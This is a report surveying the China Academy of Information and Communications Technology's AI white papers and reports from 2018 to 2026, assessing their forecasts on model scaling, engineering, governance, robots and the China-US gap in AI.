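# CAICT's white papers and reports on artificial intelligence in China

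## CAICT and its AI publications

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信息通信研究院) is a research institute in Beijing under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). It tests telecommunications equipment, works on technical standards, helps ministries draft policy and publishes surveys of the industries it studies. Since 2018 it has also published general surveys of artificial intelligence at irregular intervals, most recently in January 2026. Each covers the state of the technology and its uses in industry, and the later ones also cover the rules governments are writing for it. The best known abroad is the *Artificial Intelligence White Paper* (2022), which has been translated into English in full.

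### The institute and its ministry

CAICT began in 1957 as the research academy of the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications. According to its member profile at the Enterprise Ethereum Alliance, a blockchain industry body, it became the Telecommunications Research Institute of the Ministry of Information Industry in 1998 and of MIIT in 2008. People in the industry still sometimes use the old English abbreviation, CATR, according to DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), a reference work from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

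CAICT's *Product and Service Guide* (产品服务导册, 2021) describes it as a public research institution directly under MIIT (直属科研事业单位). Chinese public institutions of this type, which include universities and hospitals, belong to the state but are not government departments, so CAICT does not make policy in its own name. It does, however, do much of the drafting. By its own count, it led the supporting work on 17 national-level and 112 ministry-level documents between 2013 and mid-2021. On AI, it worked on the State Council's development plan and MIIT's three-year action plan. Its surveys of Chinese AI policy therefore partly cover texts that its own staff helped write.

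CAICT also sells services. The AI page of the guide lists trials of key technologies, assessments of "trustworthy AI", graded evaluations of AI systems, and consulting on standards, policy and industrial planning. The intended customers include governments at every level. According to DigiChina, CAICT also has regulatory roles: it handles technical certification in the national 5G trials, sits on working groups of the committee that sets information security standards, and is one of the outside bodies certified to take part in cybersecurity reviews.

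### What "white paper" means here

Governments often use the term "white paper" for an official statement of policy, as China's State Council does. CAICT uses it more loosely, as companies and research bodies do, for a long survey of a field. The front matter makes this fairly clear. CAICT holds the copyright and asks anyone who quotes the text to credit CAICT, without mentioning the ministry. In the preface of the 2022 white paper it invites criticism and correction, and in January 2026 it apologised for faults due to lack of time and the writing group's limited knowledge. Such apologies are a standard courtesy in Chinese reports, but ministries do not include them in regulations.

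CAICT's 2018 AI security white paper, excerpted in translation by DigiChina (2019), urged the government to speed up work on a unified personal information law. China passed such a law in 2021. The paper shows CAICT, as an adviser, arguing for something that was not yet policy, though the sequence does not prove that CAICT brought the law about.

The papers are still not independent of the ministry. In 2018, DigiChina read them as evidence of how both CAICT and MIIT saw a technology, and as an attempt by MIIT to claim a role in fields where several centres of power in the Chinese party-state were competing. It seems right to read them this way, as expert opinion from the ministry's advisers. They are useful for learning what those advisers think important, but are no substitute for the text of a plan or regulation.

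### The general surveys

The earliest general survey called a white paper is the *AI Development White Paper* (人工智能发展白皮书). CAICT published its volume on industrial applications (产业应用篇, 2018) jointly with China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA). A companion volume covers technical architecture (技术架构篇). The *AI Development Report* (人工智能发展报告, 2024) followed the 2022 white paper, and the *AI Industry Development Research Report* (人工智能产业发展研究报告) followed in 2026. This last report has 2025 in its title and is called the 2025 report below.

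| Date | Edition | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Industrial applications volume | Chips and software frameworks, AI products, six fields of use, recommendations |
| April 2022 | 2022 white paper | Policy, technology, applications, governance |
| December 2024 | 2024 report | Overall situation, technology, applications, safety governance, outlook |
| January 2026 | 2025 report | Technology and industry, applications, supporting ecosystem, safety governance, international cooperation, outlook |

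In its service guide, CAICT lists the founding of the AIIA among its own achievements. The alliance was therefore not an outside partner in 2018, and publishing jointly with it added industry contacts more than an independent view.

The 2018 volume catalogues a field that then consisted mainly of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. CAICT divided the industry into three layers: chips and software platforms at the bottom, products such as speech recognition, face recognition, robots and smart speakers in the middle, and applications in particular fields at the top. The volume covers six such fields: medicine, education, transport, public safety, finance and the home. It is most analytical about the bottom layer. CAICT compared the frameworks in which engineers build neural networks to the Android operating system, because whoever controls the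 framework can shape both the chips below it and the services above it. It saw Google, with its TensorFlow framework and its own TPU chips, as the clearest case. According to CAICT, leading foreign companies were building upward from the chip, while Chinese companies were stronger in frameworks and especially in applications.

Some of the evidence is thin. In the chapter on public safety, CAICT contrasted a success for face recognition in Beijing with a failure in London. It reported that face recognition in Tiananmen Square over the 2017 National Day holiday raised more than 90 alarms and correctly identified more than 50 people, whereas only two of 104 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's system were correct. CAICT cited a newspaper, the *Independent*, for the London figure but gave no source for the Beijing one. Elsewhere, the market shares given for smartphone voice assistants (46% for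 Google, 40.1% for Apple, and 13% each for Baidu and Samsung) add up to 112%.

The outlook was cautious. CAICT saw no sign yet of "strong AI", meaning a machine with general, human-like intelligence, and thought fully driverless cars might be a long way off. It expected people and machines to work together, with the machine's share growing. It also held that the danger in AI came from systems too weak to cope with complicated surroundings, not from systems strong enough to threaten human survival, as some feared. Its five recommendations covered data, safety, shared platforms, research beyond deep learning, and preparation for lost jobs. Much of this was soon out of date. Six years later, CAICT's 2024 report placed AI at the initial stage of a move towards general intelligence. The 2025 report noted that cars able to drive themselves within set limits were in commercial operation, and it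 covered "frontier risks" alongside present ones.

The series has appeared irregularly. The white paper of April 2022 came forty months after the December 2018 volume, the 2024 report came thirty-two months after that, and the latest volume followed thirteen months later. The gap in 2023 is the best documented. CAICT's *Collection of 2023 white papers* has 22 titles, including surveys of blockchain, the metaverse, quantum information and brain-computer interfaces, but none has AI as its declared subject, although CAICT later described 2023 as the year large AI models burst forth in China. The list covers only the institute's main series, so it rules out a general AI survey there but not shorter AI papers elsewhere. The *Collection of 2024 white papers* (2024), which runs to September, has no AI title either. This is consistent with the next survey appearing in December.

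It is unclear whether CAICT published a general survey of AI in 2019, 2020 or 2021. Its known AI papers from those years each cover a single theme. In June 2019 it issued, again with the AIIA, a white paper on AI in mobile phones (手机人工智能技术与应用白皮书, 2019), and in July 2021 it published a paper on trustworthy AI that drew attention abroad. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2023), a research group at Georgetown University, listed its most noteworthy translations of Chinese white papers on the AI industry, and the only general survey by CAICT among them was from 2022. This is weak evidence that CAICT published none from 2019 to 2021, because the list covers only selected translations.

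The year in a title is the year the report belongs to, which may not be the year it was published. The latest report has 2025 on its cover, with the date January 2026 beneath, and its serial number, 202516, appears to mark it as the sixteenth item in the 2025 series. Similarly, CAICT published a white paper on the global digital economy labelled "(2023)" in January 2024.

### From white paper to blue book

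CAICT's main series is called 集智, which the institute translates as "Gathering Intelligence". In a short notice at the front of the 2024 report, CAICT announces that the 集智 white papers are now called 集智 blue books (蓝皮书). It promises to keep the same editorial principles and quality standards, but gives no reason for the change. In Chinese publishing, "blue book" usually suggests a research institution's analysis, while "white paper" sounds official, as described above. The new label therefore fits the contents better, which may be why CAICT adopted it, though this is a guess.

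The change also matters less than it may seem, because "white paper" had long been the name of the series as well as a word in individual titles, and several items in the 2023 collection were titled "research reports" or "development reports". CAICT had used "blue book" before, in the *World AI Industry Development Blue Book* (2018世界人工智能产业发展蓝皮书, 2018), which combined CAICT's own text with material from the American research firm Gartner. That was a broad survey too, and CAICT took market forecasts from it for the white paper of December 2018. A search for 人工智能白皮书 will miss the successors of the 2022 white paper, which have neither "white paper" nor "blue book" in their titles.

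### Papers on single themes

Besides its general surveys of AI, CAICT publishes papers that each cover one part of the field. Foreign writers sometimes cite one of these simply as "the CAICT white paper". Four of these papers are the most relevant to this report.

- The AI security white paper of 2018, in DigiChina's translation, sorts the subject into the risks that AI creates, its uses in security work (including censorship and the monitoring of public opinion), and the management of both.
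- The trustworthy AI white paper of July 2021, written with a research arm of the e-commerce company JD, recommends technical protections for AI systems, new legislation, commercial AI insurance and, as CSET summarises it, caution in research on artificial general intelligence.
- The AI frameworks white paper of February 2022 takes up the software that the 2018 volume had compared to Android, and sets Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore beside the American TensorFlow and PyTorch.
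- The white paper on AI-generated content, also of 2022, concerns text, images, sound and video that models produce.

The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), another institute under MIIT, also publishes AI white papers. CSET lists three, two on AI standardisation in general (2018 and 2021) and one on security standards (2019). CESI's papers are easy to confuse with CAICT's because the two institutes share a parent ministry and the papers have similar titles.

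### Format and vocabulary

The general surveys follow a loose pattern. A preface of a page or two states the main thesis, which in the 2022 white paper is that innovation, engineering and trustworthiness will define the next stage of AI. Chapters on technology and on applications follow, and later editions add one on governance. The 2024 and 2025 reports both close with a chapter called 发展展望 ("development outlook"). The pattern was not yet settled in 2018, when safety had no chapter of its own and the outlook shared the last pages with the recommendations.

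No edition from 2018, 2024 or 2026 names its authors in the front matter, and the preface of the 2025 report refers only to an anonymous "writing group" (编写组). The institute as a whole is responsible for the reports, and readers cannot tell which department wrote a chapter or whether the people who wrote about a policy had also helped to draft it. Some figures come from outside bodies, such as the market research firms IDC and Gartner or the research group Epoch AI, while others are labelled only "source: CAICT".

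The editions from 2022 onwards use several specialist terms. A large model (大模型) is a large neural network trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. In the 2024 report, CAICT treats the shift from single-task programs to models that handle many tasks as the start of a new paradigm. An agent (智能体) is a system that uses a large model to plan and carry out a task, usually by calling on other software. Embodied intelligence (具身智能) is AI with a physical body, such as a robot.

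The most distinctive phrase is "engineering capability" (工程化能力), whose meaning is unclear in English. CAICT uses it for the tools and processes that turn a trained model into a working product. In the 2024 report, CAICT includes data processing, training, fine-tuning, deployment, application building, monitoring and security, and calls engineering the bridge between the laboratory and production. A country or company could be behind in inventing models and still have strong engineering capability.

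Trustworthy AI (可信人工智能) means AI that is reliable, explainable, fair and protective of privacy, together with the methods for making it so. CAICT's white paper on the subject and its service guide offering trustworthy AI assessments both date from July 2021. Because CAICT offers these assessments, it has a commercial interest in the demand for testing. This does not discredit the idea, which many governments and companies share.

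Fangsheng (方升) is CAICT's own set of benchmark tests for large models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to give different models comparable scores. The 2025 report uses Fangsheng results to measure a year's progress in large models and to compare agents with models on complex tasks. CAICT therefore designs the test, runs it and interprets the scores. It has similar schemes for AI chips and software (AISHPerf) and for the quality of training data (ADAQ).

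The core AI industry (人工智能核心产业) covers the firms and revenue that count as AI proper, not the much larger industries that use AI. The boundary is disputed, and a small shift in it can change the total a lot. CAICT measured a "market" (市场规模) in the 2018 volume and a "core industry" in the 2025 report, so the two figures do not form a single growth series.

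## The 2022 white paper

CAICT published the *Artificial Intelligence White Paper* (人工智能白皮书（2022年）) on 12 April 2022, and an English translation followed on 6 June, according to CSET's *Translation Snapshot* on Chinese AI white papers (2023). The white paper appeared early in China's 14th Five-Year Plan (2021–2025), two years after the American company OpenAI announced GPT-3, then the best-known large model, and seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

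### Three dimensions

CAICT's thesis was that AI was entering a new stage. Over the previous decade, better algorithms, faster chips and more data had brought AI out of the laboratory. From then on, CAICT argued, technical innovation, engineering practice (工程实践), and trustworthiness and safety (可信安全) would define AI's direction. CAICT presented the three as concurrent. Companies had worked on all of them for years, and progress on one supported the others, but engineering and safety now mattered more than before.

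The white paper's scheme is so broad that almost any later event fits it. CAICT's narrower claim, that engineering capability would decide whether an AI company could serve many industries quickly, could have turned out wrong.

Under innovation, CAICT gave most attention to large models, which it also called pre-trained models (预训练模型). It also described efforts to shrink models enough to run on a phone, by pruning parts of the network or storing its numbers less precisely. Citing OpenAI, CAICT reported that the computation that models required had outgrown the chips by a factor of ten thousand. It considered brain-like chips, quantum computing and chips that compute inside their own memory still exploratory.

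The engineering part describes a move from "small workshops" (小作坊), which built each AI system as a separate project, to standard production. One of CAICT's examples was MLOps, a set of practices that gives the people who build a model, run it and use it in the business a shared, fixed routine for testing, releasing and updating it. Another was automated machine learning, in which software chooses a model's settings or even its structure, though CAICT conceded that this worked only for certain steps and fields, such as speech recognition. The approach to engineering has lasted better than some of the tools. By the 2025 report, CAICT counted more than 100 Chinese platforms offering large models as a service, so many companies now adapt a ready-made model, whereas in 2022 CAICT had pictured them managing many of their own.

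CAICT's discussion of trustworthiness began with stability, meaning resistance to attack. It cited an experiment in which researchers put stickers on a stop sign and a driving system read it as a speed limit. CAICT considered methods for explaining a model's decisions to be at an early stage. It also warned that stability, fairness and explainability can conflict, so working on one alone may damage another. It added that a sound algorithm is not enough if the operating system or hardware it runs on is insecure.

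### China and the United States

CAICT opened the policy chapter by reporting that more than 40 countries and regions had made AI a national strategy since 2016. It portrayed the United States as the leader defending its position. The US government had set up a national AI office and a task force on research resources, and had raised its non-defence AI budget for 2021 by about 30%, to $1.5 billion. CAICT also mentioned $100 billion for research in AI and other fields under the US Innovation and Competition Act, a bill that Congress never enacted in that form.

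CAICT cited China's Five-Year Plan, which names AI among the frontier fields for major state projects and calls for clusters of AI companies. It then listed two sets of pilot zones. MIIT had backed a second batch of zones for applying AI in April 2021, including Beijing, Hangzhou and Guangzhou. The Ministry of Science and Technology had approved 15 zones for AI development and, according to CSET, planned to have 20 by 2023. CAICT gave public funding figures for the European Union, the United States and Britain, but not for China.

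CAICT did not rank the two countries. It compared their policies and a few model scores, and the two most prominent scores need correcting or qualifying. CAICT reported that ERNIE 3.0, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, had scored above 90% on GLUE, a set of English language tests. The Baidu paper it cited, *ERNIE 3.0* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021), gives that score for SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE on which the model scored 90.6% and people scored 89.8%. The mistake makes Baidu's result look less impressive than it was.

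The other score is for WenLan, a model from the WuDao project that matches pictures with text. CAICT put it 37.0% ahead of OpenAI's CLIP on RUC-CAS-WenLan, a Chinese data set that WenLan's developers had compiled to train the model. OpenAI had trained CLIP on English captions. The result is therefore weak evidence of which country had the better technology.

Ding and Xiao (2023) gave firmer evidence that Chinese models were close to Western ones. In *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, they studied 26 Chinese models and concluded, from their size and their results on English tests, that the best were not far behind. Only three of the 26 teams explicitly reported training without chips from the American company Nvidia, and some cut training short for lack of computing power. The white paper's pages on chips name several Chinese start-ups but mention neither Nvidia nor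 American export controls, which Washington tightened sharply six months after the paper came out. This omission is the most serious gap in its account of the United States.

The white paper also gives no national figure for the size of China's AI industry. None of its five charts covers revenue, and the outlook states only that the industry will keep growing.

### Governance: from soft law to hard law

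CAICT divided AI's risks into flaws in the technology, strains on existing law, and harm to ethics and social order. Its examples vary in quality, as some come from court rulings and others from news portals and the *Daily Mail*. One example is Xsolla, a Russian payments company that dismissed 147 employees in August 2021 after an algorithm classified them as unproductive.

The chapter mainly argues that governments were moving from "soft law" (软法), meaning ethical principles that nobody can enforce, to "hard law" (硬法), meaning statutes and regulations. CAICT dated the trend for such principles to 2017, when a conference at Asilomar in California produced a well-known list. It saw the shift to hard law in the European Union's draft AI Act of April 2021, the first attempt at a systematic law. It described the United States as cautious about regulating AI, to protect innovation. The American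 bills it listed, on algorithms and biometric data, never passed.

In CAICT's account, China was using both ethical norms and law to govern AI. A national expert committee had issued norms in September 2021, and the Personal Information Protection Law took effect that November. CAICT acknowledged that China had no single law on AI. It also noted that governments around the world were writing rules for particular uses, such as driverless cars, medical devices and face recognition.

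Developments in China supported this reading. According to a timeline on *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page by the Berlin-based China research institute MERICS, a government portal for registering recommendation algorithms opened in August 2022, and rules on synthetic content followed in November. Both measures were binding, and each applied to a particular kind of service. Also in August, the Ministry of Science and Technology's 2022 guide for major AI projects (2022年度项目申报指南) included a research task on legislation for trustworthy AI. Another ministry was therefore using CAICT's vocabulary, though it may not have taken it from CAICT.

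CAICT added two proposals of its own, one of which is an AI security framework made up of goals, capabilities, technologies and management. A company decides what its system must be secure against, then works out what capabilities that requires and provides them through technical tools and internal rules. The framework dates from at least December 2020, when the publication cited in CAICT's footnote appeared.

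The other proposal is a way of sorting AI systems. CAICT complained that laws in Europe, the United States, Canada and China either demanded classification without explaining how to do it, or merely listed typical systems, which is no help when a new kind appears. It suggested two scales:

- By autonomy, a system assists a person, shares the work with a person, or acts entirely on its own.
- By importance and potential harm, it carries medium-to-low, high or ultra-high risk.

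Combining the two gives nine categories. The idea has some merit, because people have less chance to catch a mistake when a system acts alone than when it only advises. But CAICT did not set thresholds, assign real systems to the categories or attach duties to them. A regulator would have had to supply the method, which CAICT had found missing elsewhere.

### Larger models and the 300-fold rate

CAICT expected pre-trained models to keep growing and to handle more languages and more types of data. Some models already combined text, images and speech in 2022. CAICT was right about the types of data, and its 2025 report describes commercial models that reason about pictures as well as words, and others that generate images and video.

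On size, CAICT was right about the direction and badly wrong about the speed. It wrote that parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and training data were both growing 300-fold a year. It offered this as a current trend, not a long-range forecast, and added only that enlarging both would remain the way forward in the short term. But the rate was already implausible, as a worked example shows. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020. After one year of 300-fold growth:

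175 billion × 300 = 52.5 trillion

A second year of growth at that rate would give 15,750 trillion parameters. CAICT later put Qwen3-Max, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at about 1 trillion, less than six times the size of GPT-3, which came out five years earlier.

The rate doesn't hold for training data either. According to Ding and Xiao, ERNIE 3.0 was trained on 375 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 2021. A 300-fold increase would have brought that to 112.5 trillion a year later, about three times what Qwen3-Max used in 2025.

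*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) gives a much lower growth rate. It fits a trend to notable models from 2018 to 2022 and finds that parameter counts grew by 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, or about eightfold. It finds no trend among models above 70 billion parameters.

CAICT did not explain how it reached 300, and it labelled the accompanying chart a schematic diagram (示意图). It may have had in mind "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network for each input and so can grow with little extra computation. Alibaba took its M6 series from 100 billion parameters in March 2021 to 10 trillion that October. By Ding and Xiao's figures, the larger M6 had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but needed only about a fiftieth of the computation to train. If CAICT mixed such models with ordinary ones, the rate is a poor measure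 of how fast AI was improving. Competition over model size was also easing. Ding and Xiao link this to Chinchilla, a model from Google's laboratory DeepMind, which showed that adding training data was perhaps as important as adding parameters. DeepMind had described Chinchilla about two weeks before the white paper came out.

### The other forecasts

The passage on generative AI has held up best. CAICT predicted that listening, speaking, reading and writing would come together in one technology, and it already listed writing and code generation among the uses. It did not foresee a general assistant that anyone could talk to. It thought of the technology as a tool for producing content, and its main examples were digital newsreaders at state media, which turn a script into video. CAICT took the same view that September in its white paper with JD Explore Academy on AI-generated content (人工智能生成内容（AIGC）白皮书,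 2022), where it expected the media, online shopping, film and entertainment to benefit first.

CAICT did worse with "knowledge computing" (知识计算). The idea was to store facts in a structured form, often a knowledge graph (a network of things and their relations), and build them into deep learning. CAICT saw this as a way to move from perception, such as recognising a face, to cognition, such as reasoning with incomplete information. It also hoped the models would be easier to explain.

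Baidu had tried something similar. Sun and colleagues describe how ERNIE 3.0 was trained on facts from a knowledge graph, each paired with a matching sentence from an encyclopedia. Part of the fact or the sentence was hidden, and the model had to fill it in. Yet the graph supplied only 0.7 billion of roughly 540 billion tokens in the training data, and still under 1% after Baidu gave it extra weight. Later advances in reasoning mostly came from other methods. In its 2025 report, CAICT credits reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial, error and reward. Stored knowledge remains useful, chiefly as material that a model looks up before it answers.

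CAICT's prediction about AI in science was safer. DeepMind's AlphaFold2 had already predicted the shapes of proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods, and a Chinese-American team had won a 2020 supercomputing prize for simulating molecules a thousand times faster than earlier work. CAICT expected similar methods to spread through chemistry, materials science and engineering, and it was clearly right. Within months of the white paper, the Ministry of Science and Technology made the combination of AI and science one of five directions in a programme worth 472 million yuan. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

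CAICT's forecast about traditional industries was only half right. It expected them to become more deeply involved in the AI industry's development and perhaps even lead it, with the most advanced firms in each sector selling AI systems to the rest. At the end of 2022, *Industrial Application of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Xu Wenwei, Xiao Lizhi and Liu He, 2022) reported that applying AI in industry was still extremely difficult and that success depended on how well a company had prepared its data. Adoption has since broadened, but CAICT says in its 2025 report that services adopted AI fastest. The leading companies in that report are mostly model developers such as OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, not manufacturers or banks.

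Two numerical forecasts in the white paper come from outside CAICT. One, from the market research firm IDC, put the world's data at 163 zettabytes by 2025 (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). This can be checked roughly against the official *Digital China Development Report* (数字中国发展报告（2022年）, 2023), which gives China's output for 2022 as 8.1 zettabytes, or 10.5% of the world total. That implies about 77 zettabytes worldwide. Reaching 163 three years later would have taken growth of 28% a year, somewhat faster than the 22.7% that China recorded in 2022. IDC's figure was therefore high but not absurd, if both sources count data the same way.

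The other forecast came from the consultancy Deloitte, which expected AI in Chinese manufacturing to grow by more than 40% a year for five years, or more than fivefold in total. CAICT gave neither a starting value nor a reference, so readers cannot check the forecast from the white paper.

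## The reports of December 2024 and January 2026

In 2022, CAICT treated large models as one line of research among several. They became the main subject of its December 2024 report, in which CAICT built the technology chapter around the models, the computing platforms that train them, the software tools for working with them and the data they need. Large models are still central to the 2025 report, but CAICT gives more space to their uses. It summed up the year as a move from "having ability" to "being useful" (从"有能力"走向"有用处").

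No newer edition of the survey appears to have come out by early December 2026. CAICT has since published shorter papers, including *Ten Keywords of the AI Industry in 2026* (2026人工智能产业十大关键词报告, 2026), in which it and its industry alliance named "accelerated diffusion" the theme of the year.

### From larger models to learning by experience

In its 2024 report, CAICT placed AI at the initial stage of a move towards general intelligence (迈向通用智能的初始阶段). It did not define general intelligence or say what would end that stage, so the claim is hard to test. Its main evidence was that a single model could now handle many tasks. Such a model also improved with more data and computing power, and specialists could adapt it to their own field.

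The expectation of steady improvement rests on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computation, parameters and data that went into it. CAICT wrote in the preface that these laws still held. In the outlook, however, it wrote that returns from pre-training, the first and largest round of training, were diminishing, and that more computing power might go into later training and into running the finished model. Its example was o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 after using reinforcement learning to improve the model's step-by-step reasoning.

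A year later, in the 2025 report, CAICT wrote that scaling was unlikely to bring a qualitative change in the short term. This extends the 2024 outlook more than it reverses it. As evidence, CAICT named three Chinese models with about a trillion parameters each (Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and Ant Group's Ling-1T) and observed that none had produced a leap like o1's. This evidence is thin, because the number of parameters is only one of the quantities in a scaling law.

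CAICT also calculated "data density", the number of training tokens per parameter, for two Alibaba models:

- Qwen2.5-32B: 18 trillion ÷ 32.5 billion ≈ 554
- Qwen3-Max: 36 trillion ÷ 1 trillion = 36

The newer model had twice the data but about thirty times the parameters. CAICT took this as a sign that developers no longer relied on raising data density, but conceded that data density depends on a model's design.

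CAICT described a shift from an "age of human data" to an "age of experience", in which models improve more and more through reinforcement learning rather than scale. According to CAICT, the most widely used method is GRPO, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With GRPO, the model produces several answers to the same problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Newer methods apply the same idea to long tasks that require planning and tool use.

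The 2024 report had already presented agents as a remedy for models that had "a brain but no hands" (有脑无手). It cited HumanEval, a programming test on which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 48.0% and GPT-4 scored 67.0%. GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4 alone when it worked as an agent, dividing up the work and revising it. By January 2026, CAICT expected agent abilities to be standard in every large model.

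The 2025 report also has a section on robots. CAICT counted 30 completed training grounds in China, where robots practise factory, household and care work. But it found that people still used humanoid robots mainly for teaching, research, performances and reception work. It also reported that many in the industry thought robots would need at least a million hours of recorded real-world behaviour, and perhaps ten million, far more than anyone had.

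### From factories to "AI Plus"

In January 2024 a State Council meeting called for AI to serve "new industrialisation" (新型工业化), with manufacturing as the main focus. For the 2024 report, CAICT accordingly surveyed makers of equipment, consumer goods and raw materials. It found large models spreading "fast at both ends, slow in the middle" (两端快、中间慢), meaning that companies used them in research and design and in marketing and services, but much less in production. CAICT argues convincingly that a production line needs immediate, predictable decisions that engineers can explain, and that large models were poor at all three.

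In August 2025 the State Council issued an opinion on its "AI Plus" (人工智能+) initiative, which calls for AI throughout the economy and society. CAICT's 2025 report has a broader scope than before, covering farming and services as well as industry. It also takes the term "AI-native" (智能原生) from the opinion, for companies and products that have AI at their core.

The same opinion describes AI as an "international public good" (国际公共产品), a phrase that President Xi Jinping and Premier Li Qiang had used earlier that year. CAICT devoted a new chapter on international cooperation to the idea. It proposed centres for open-source AI under BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and mutual recognition of AI products within an Asia-Pacific trade agreement. It also presented open models, adapted to local needs, as a way into world markets.

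### Measuring the gap with the United States

In the 2025 report, CAICT used Fangsheng to compare the leading Chinese language models with foreign ones. It found that they were about equal in basic abilities but that the Chinese models were clearly weaker in reasoning, which it named as one of the main reasons they were behind overall. A common test can show who is ahead and how fast each side is improving, but CAICT did not state the size of the gap in its text or give the number of questions, and it put all foreign models in one group. The similar scores in basic abilities may also mean only that the questions had become too easy to separate the best models, a problem CAICT acknowledged in older tests. The reasoning result is more persuasive, partly because it is unwelcome to the industry CAICT serves.

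Others later estimated the gap as a length of time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) looked up when publicly available closed models had first matched the scores of open-weight models, which anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, estimated that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

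*How far behind are open models?* compared models across 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer lag may be more accurate.

All these estimates compare open models with closed ones. They roughly measure the gap between China and the United States because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. They leave out China's closed models and anything laboratories have not released. They support CAICT's finding that Chinese models were behind, but because they combine many skills in one score, they do not support its claim that reasoning was the main weakness.

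The gap in investment was much wider. CAICT reported that American AI companies received $38.1 billion of investment in the first half of 2025, just over ten times the $3.67 billion invested in China. These figures show how readily investors fund AI companies, but they leave out the data centres that large technology companies pay for from their own revenue. Elsewhere CAICT quoted a Morgan Stanley forecast that 11 large cloud companies would make $445 billion of capital investments in 2025.

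CAICT named no source for the two investment totals, and the American total looks low. OpenAI alone announced a funding round of up to $40 billion in March 2025, so CAICT may have counted only the part already paid. CAICT also called non-state investors dominant in China because they had made 539 of the 738 disclosed investments (73%), but their share of the money invested may have been different.

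China did best in open models. CAICT reported that Chinese models' share of the world's monthly downloads peaked at 17.1%. The accompanying chart uses data from Hugging Face, an American site where developers share models. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since one automated system may download the same model many times, while people who use it through a cloud service download nothing. A second figure is a better measure of developers' choices. Among models that developers adapted from existing ones, the share based on Chinese models rose from 10% in February 2024 to 60% in August 2025, though CAICT did not say which models it had counted.

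In August 2026 the newspaper *People's Posts and Telecommunications News* (人民邮电报) put the Chinese share of downloads at 41%, also using data from Hugging Face. That figure covers only models added over the previous year, so it does not show that the Chinese share had more than doubled from 17.1%.

CAICT also made one comparison of chips, finding in its own tests that some Chinese chips ran DeepSeek-R1 about as accurately as Nvidia's H800. A model should give much the same answers on any chip that runs it correctly, so the result is good news for Chinese software engineers but doesn't show how fast or cheap the chips are, or whether they can train such a model. CAICT also mentioned American export controls on chips, which it had left out in 2022.

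### How the forecasts have fared

In the 2024 report, CAICT expected reinforcement learning to remain a priority and agents to advance quickly. Both predictions came true, though o1 had already made them easier to foresee. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October 2026, is a good example of the continued emphasis on reinforcement learning. Andreas Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and differs mainly in its later training, which Moonshot says included much more reinforcement learning. By Raschka's count, K3 was 95 days behind the closed models at its release, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

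Kimi K3 complicates CAICT's later claim about scaling. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2. The commentator She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, credits K3 with cutting the open models' lag from more than a year to about four months. Moonshot attributes the improvement to a new architecture, but outsiders cannot easily separate its effect from that of the model's larger size.

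The evidence on robots is mixed. In October 2026 Xinhua reported an estimate by the China Internet Network Information Center that Chinese companies might build more than 100,000 humanoid robots that year. The estimate doesn't measure how much useful work the robots do. CAICT was cautious in its new report on embodied intelligence the same month. According to the business newspaper Yicai (第一财经, 2026), the report includes "cool-headed reflection" on the boom and discusses how robots might move from performing to practical use.

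CAICT also expected AI to spread into production. Its 2025 report said that production's share of industrial large-model applications had risen from 18.8% to 25.9%. The direction is plausible, but the figures are weak evidence for it. The 18.8% appears to come from the 2024 chart, which CAICT drew from about 100 "outstanding cases" (优秀案例). Even in a random sample of 100, a share of that size would have a margin of error of nearly eight percentage points either way, which is more than the reported rise, and companies with outstanding cases are not a random sample. The figures also describe how applications are divided among stages of work, so they don't measure how many factories use AI.

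The forecast for cloud services was the most accurate. CAICT expected Chinese public clouds to process 2,000 trillion tokens for outside customers in 2025, up from 114 trillion in 2024 by IDC's count. IDC later put the 2025 figure at 1,944 trillion, so CAICT was about 3% too high. CAICT had most of the year's data, since it cited company figures from October. Still, growth was hard to project from the first half, when IDC counted only 536.7 trillion tokens (Yicai Global, 2025).

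These totals cover only a small part of all use. CAICT reports that the ByteDance cloud business Volcano Engine was handling 30 trillion tokens a day in October 2025. At that rate, it would have passed IDC's national total for the year in just over two months. The daily figure probably includes ByteDance's own apps, which CAICT left out of its national count. The tokens also bring in little revenue. IDC valued China's public-cloud market for model services at 3.07 billion yuan in 2025. If that covers the same services as the token count, customers paid about 1.6 yuan per million tokens.

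Other forecasts are too recent to judge. In the 2025 report, CAICT projected that the power of the world's top computing clusters would grow about 4.2-fold a year for three years, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.1 to 5.3. The power had only doubled each year since 2019. Over three years, the central estimate compounds to:

4.2 × 4.2 × 4.2 ≈ 74

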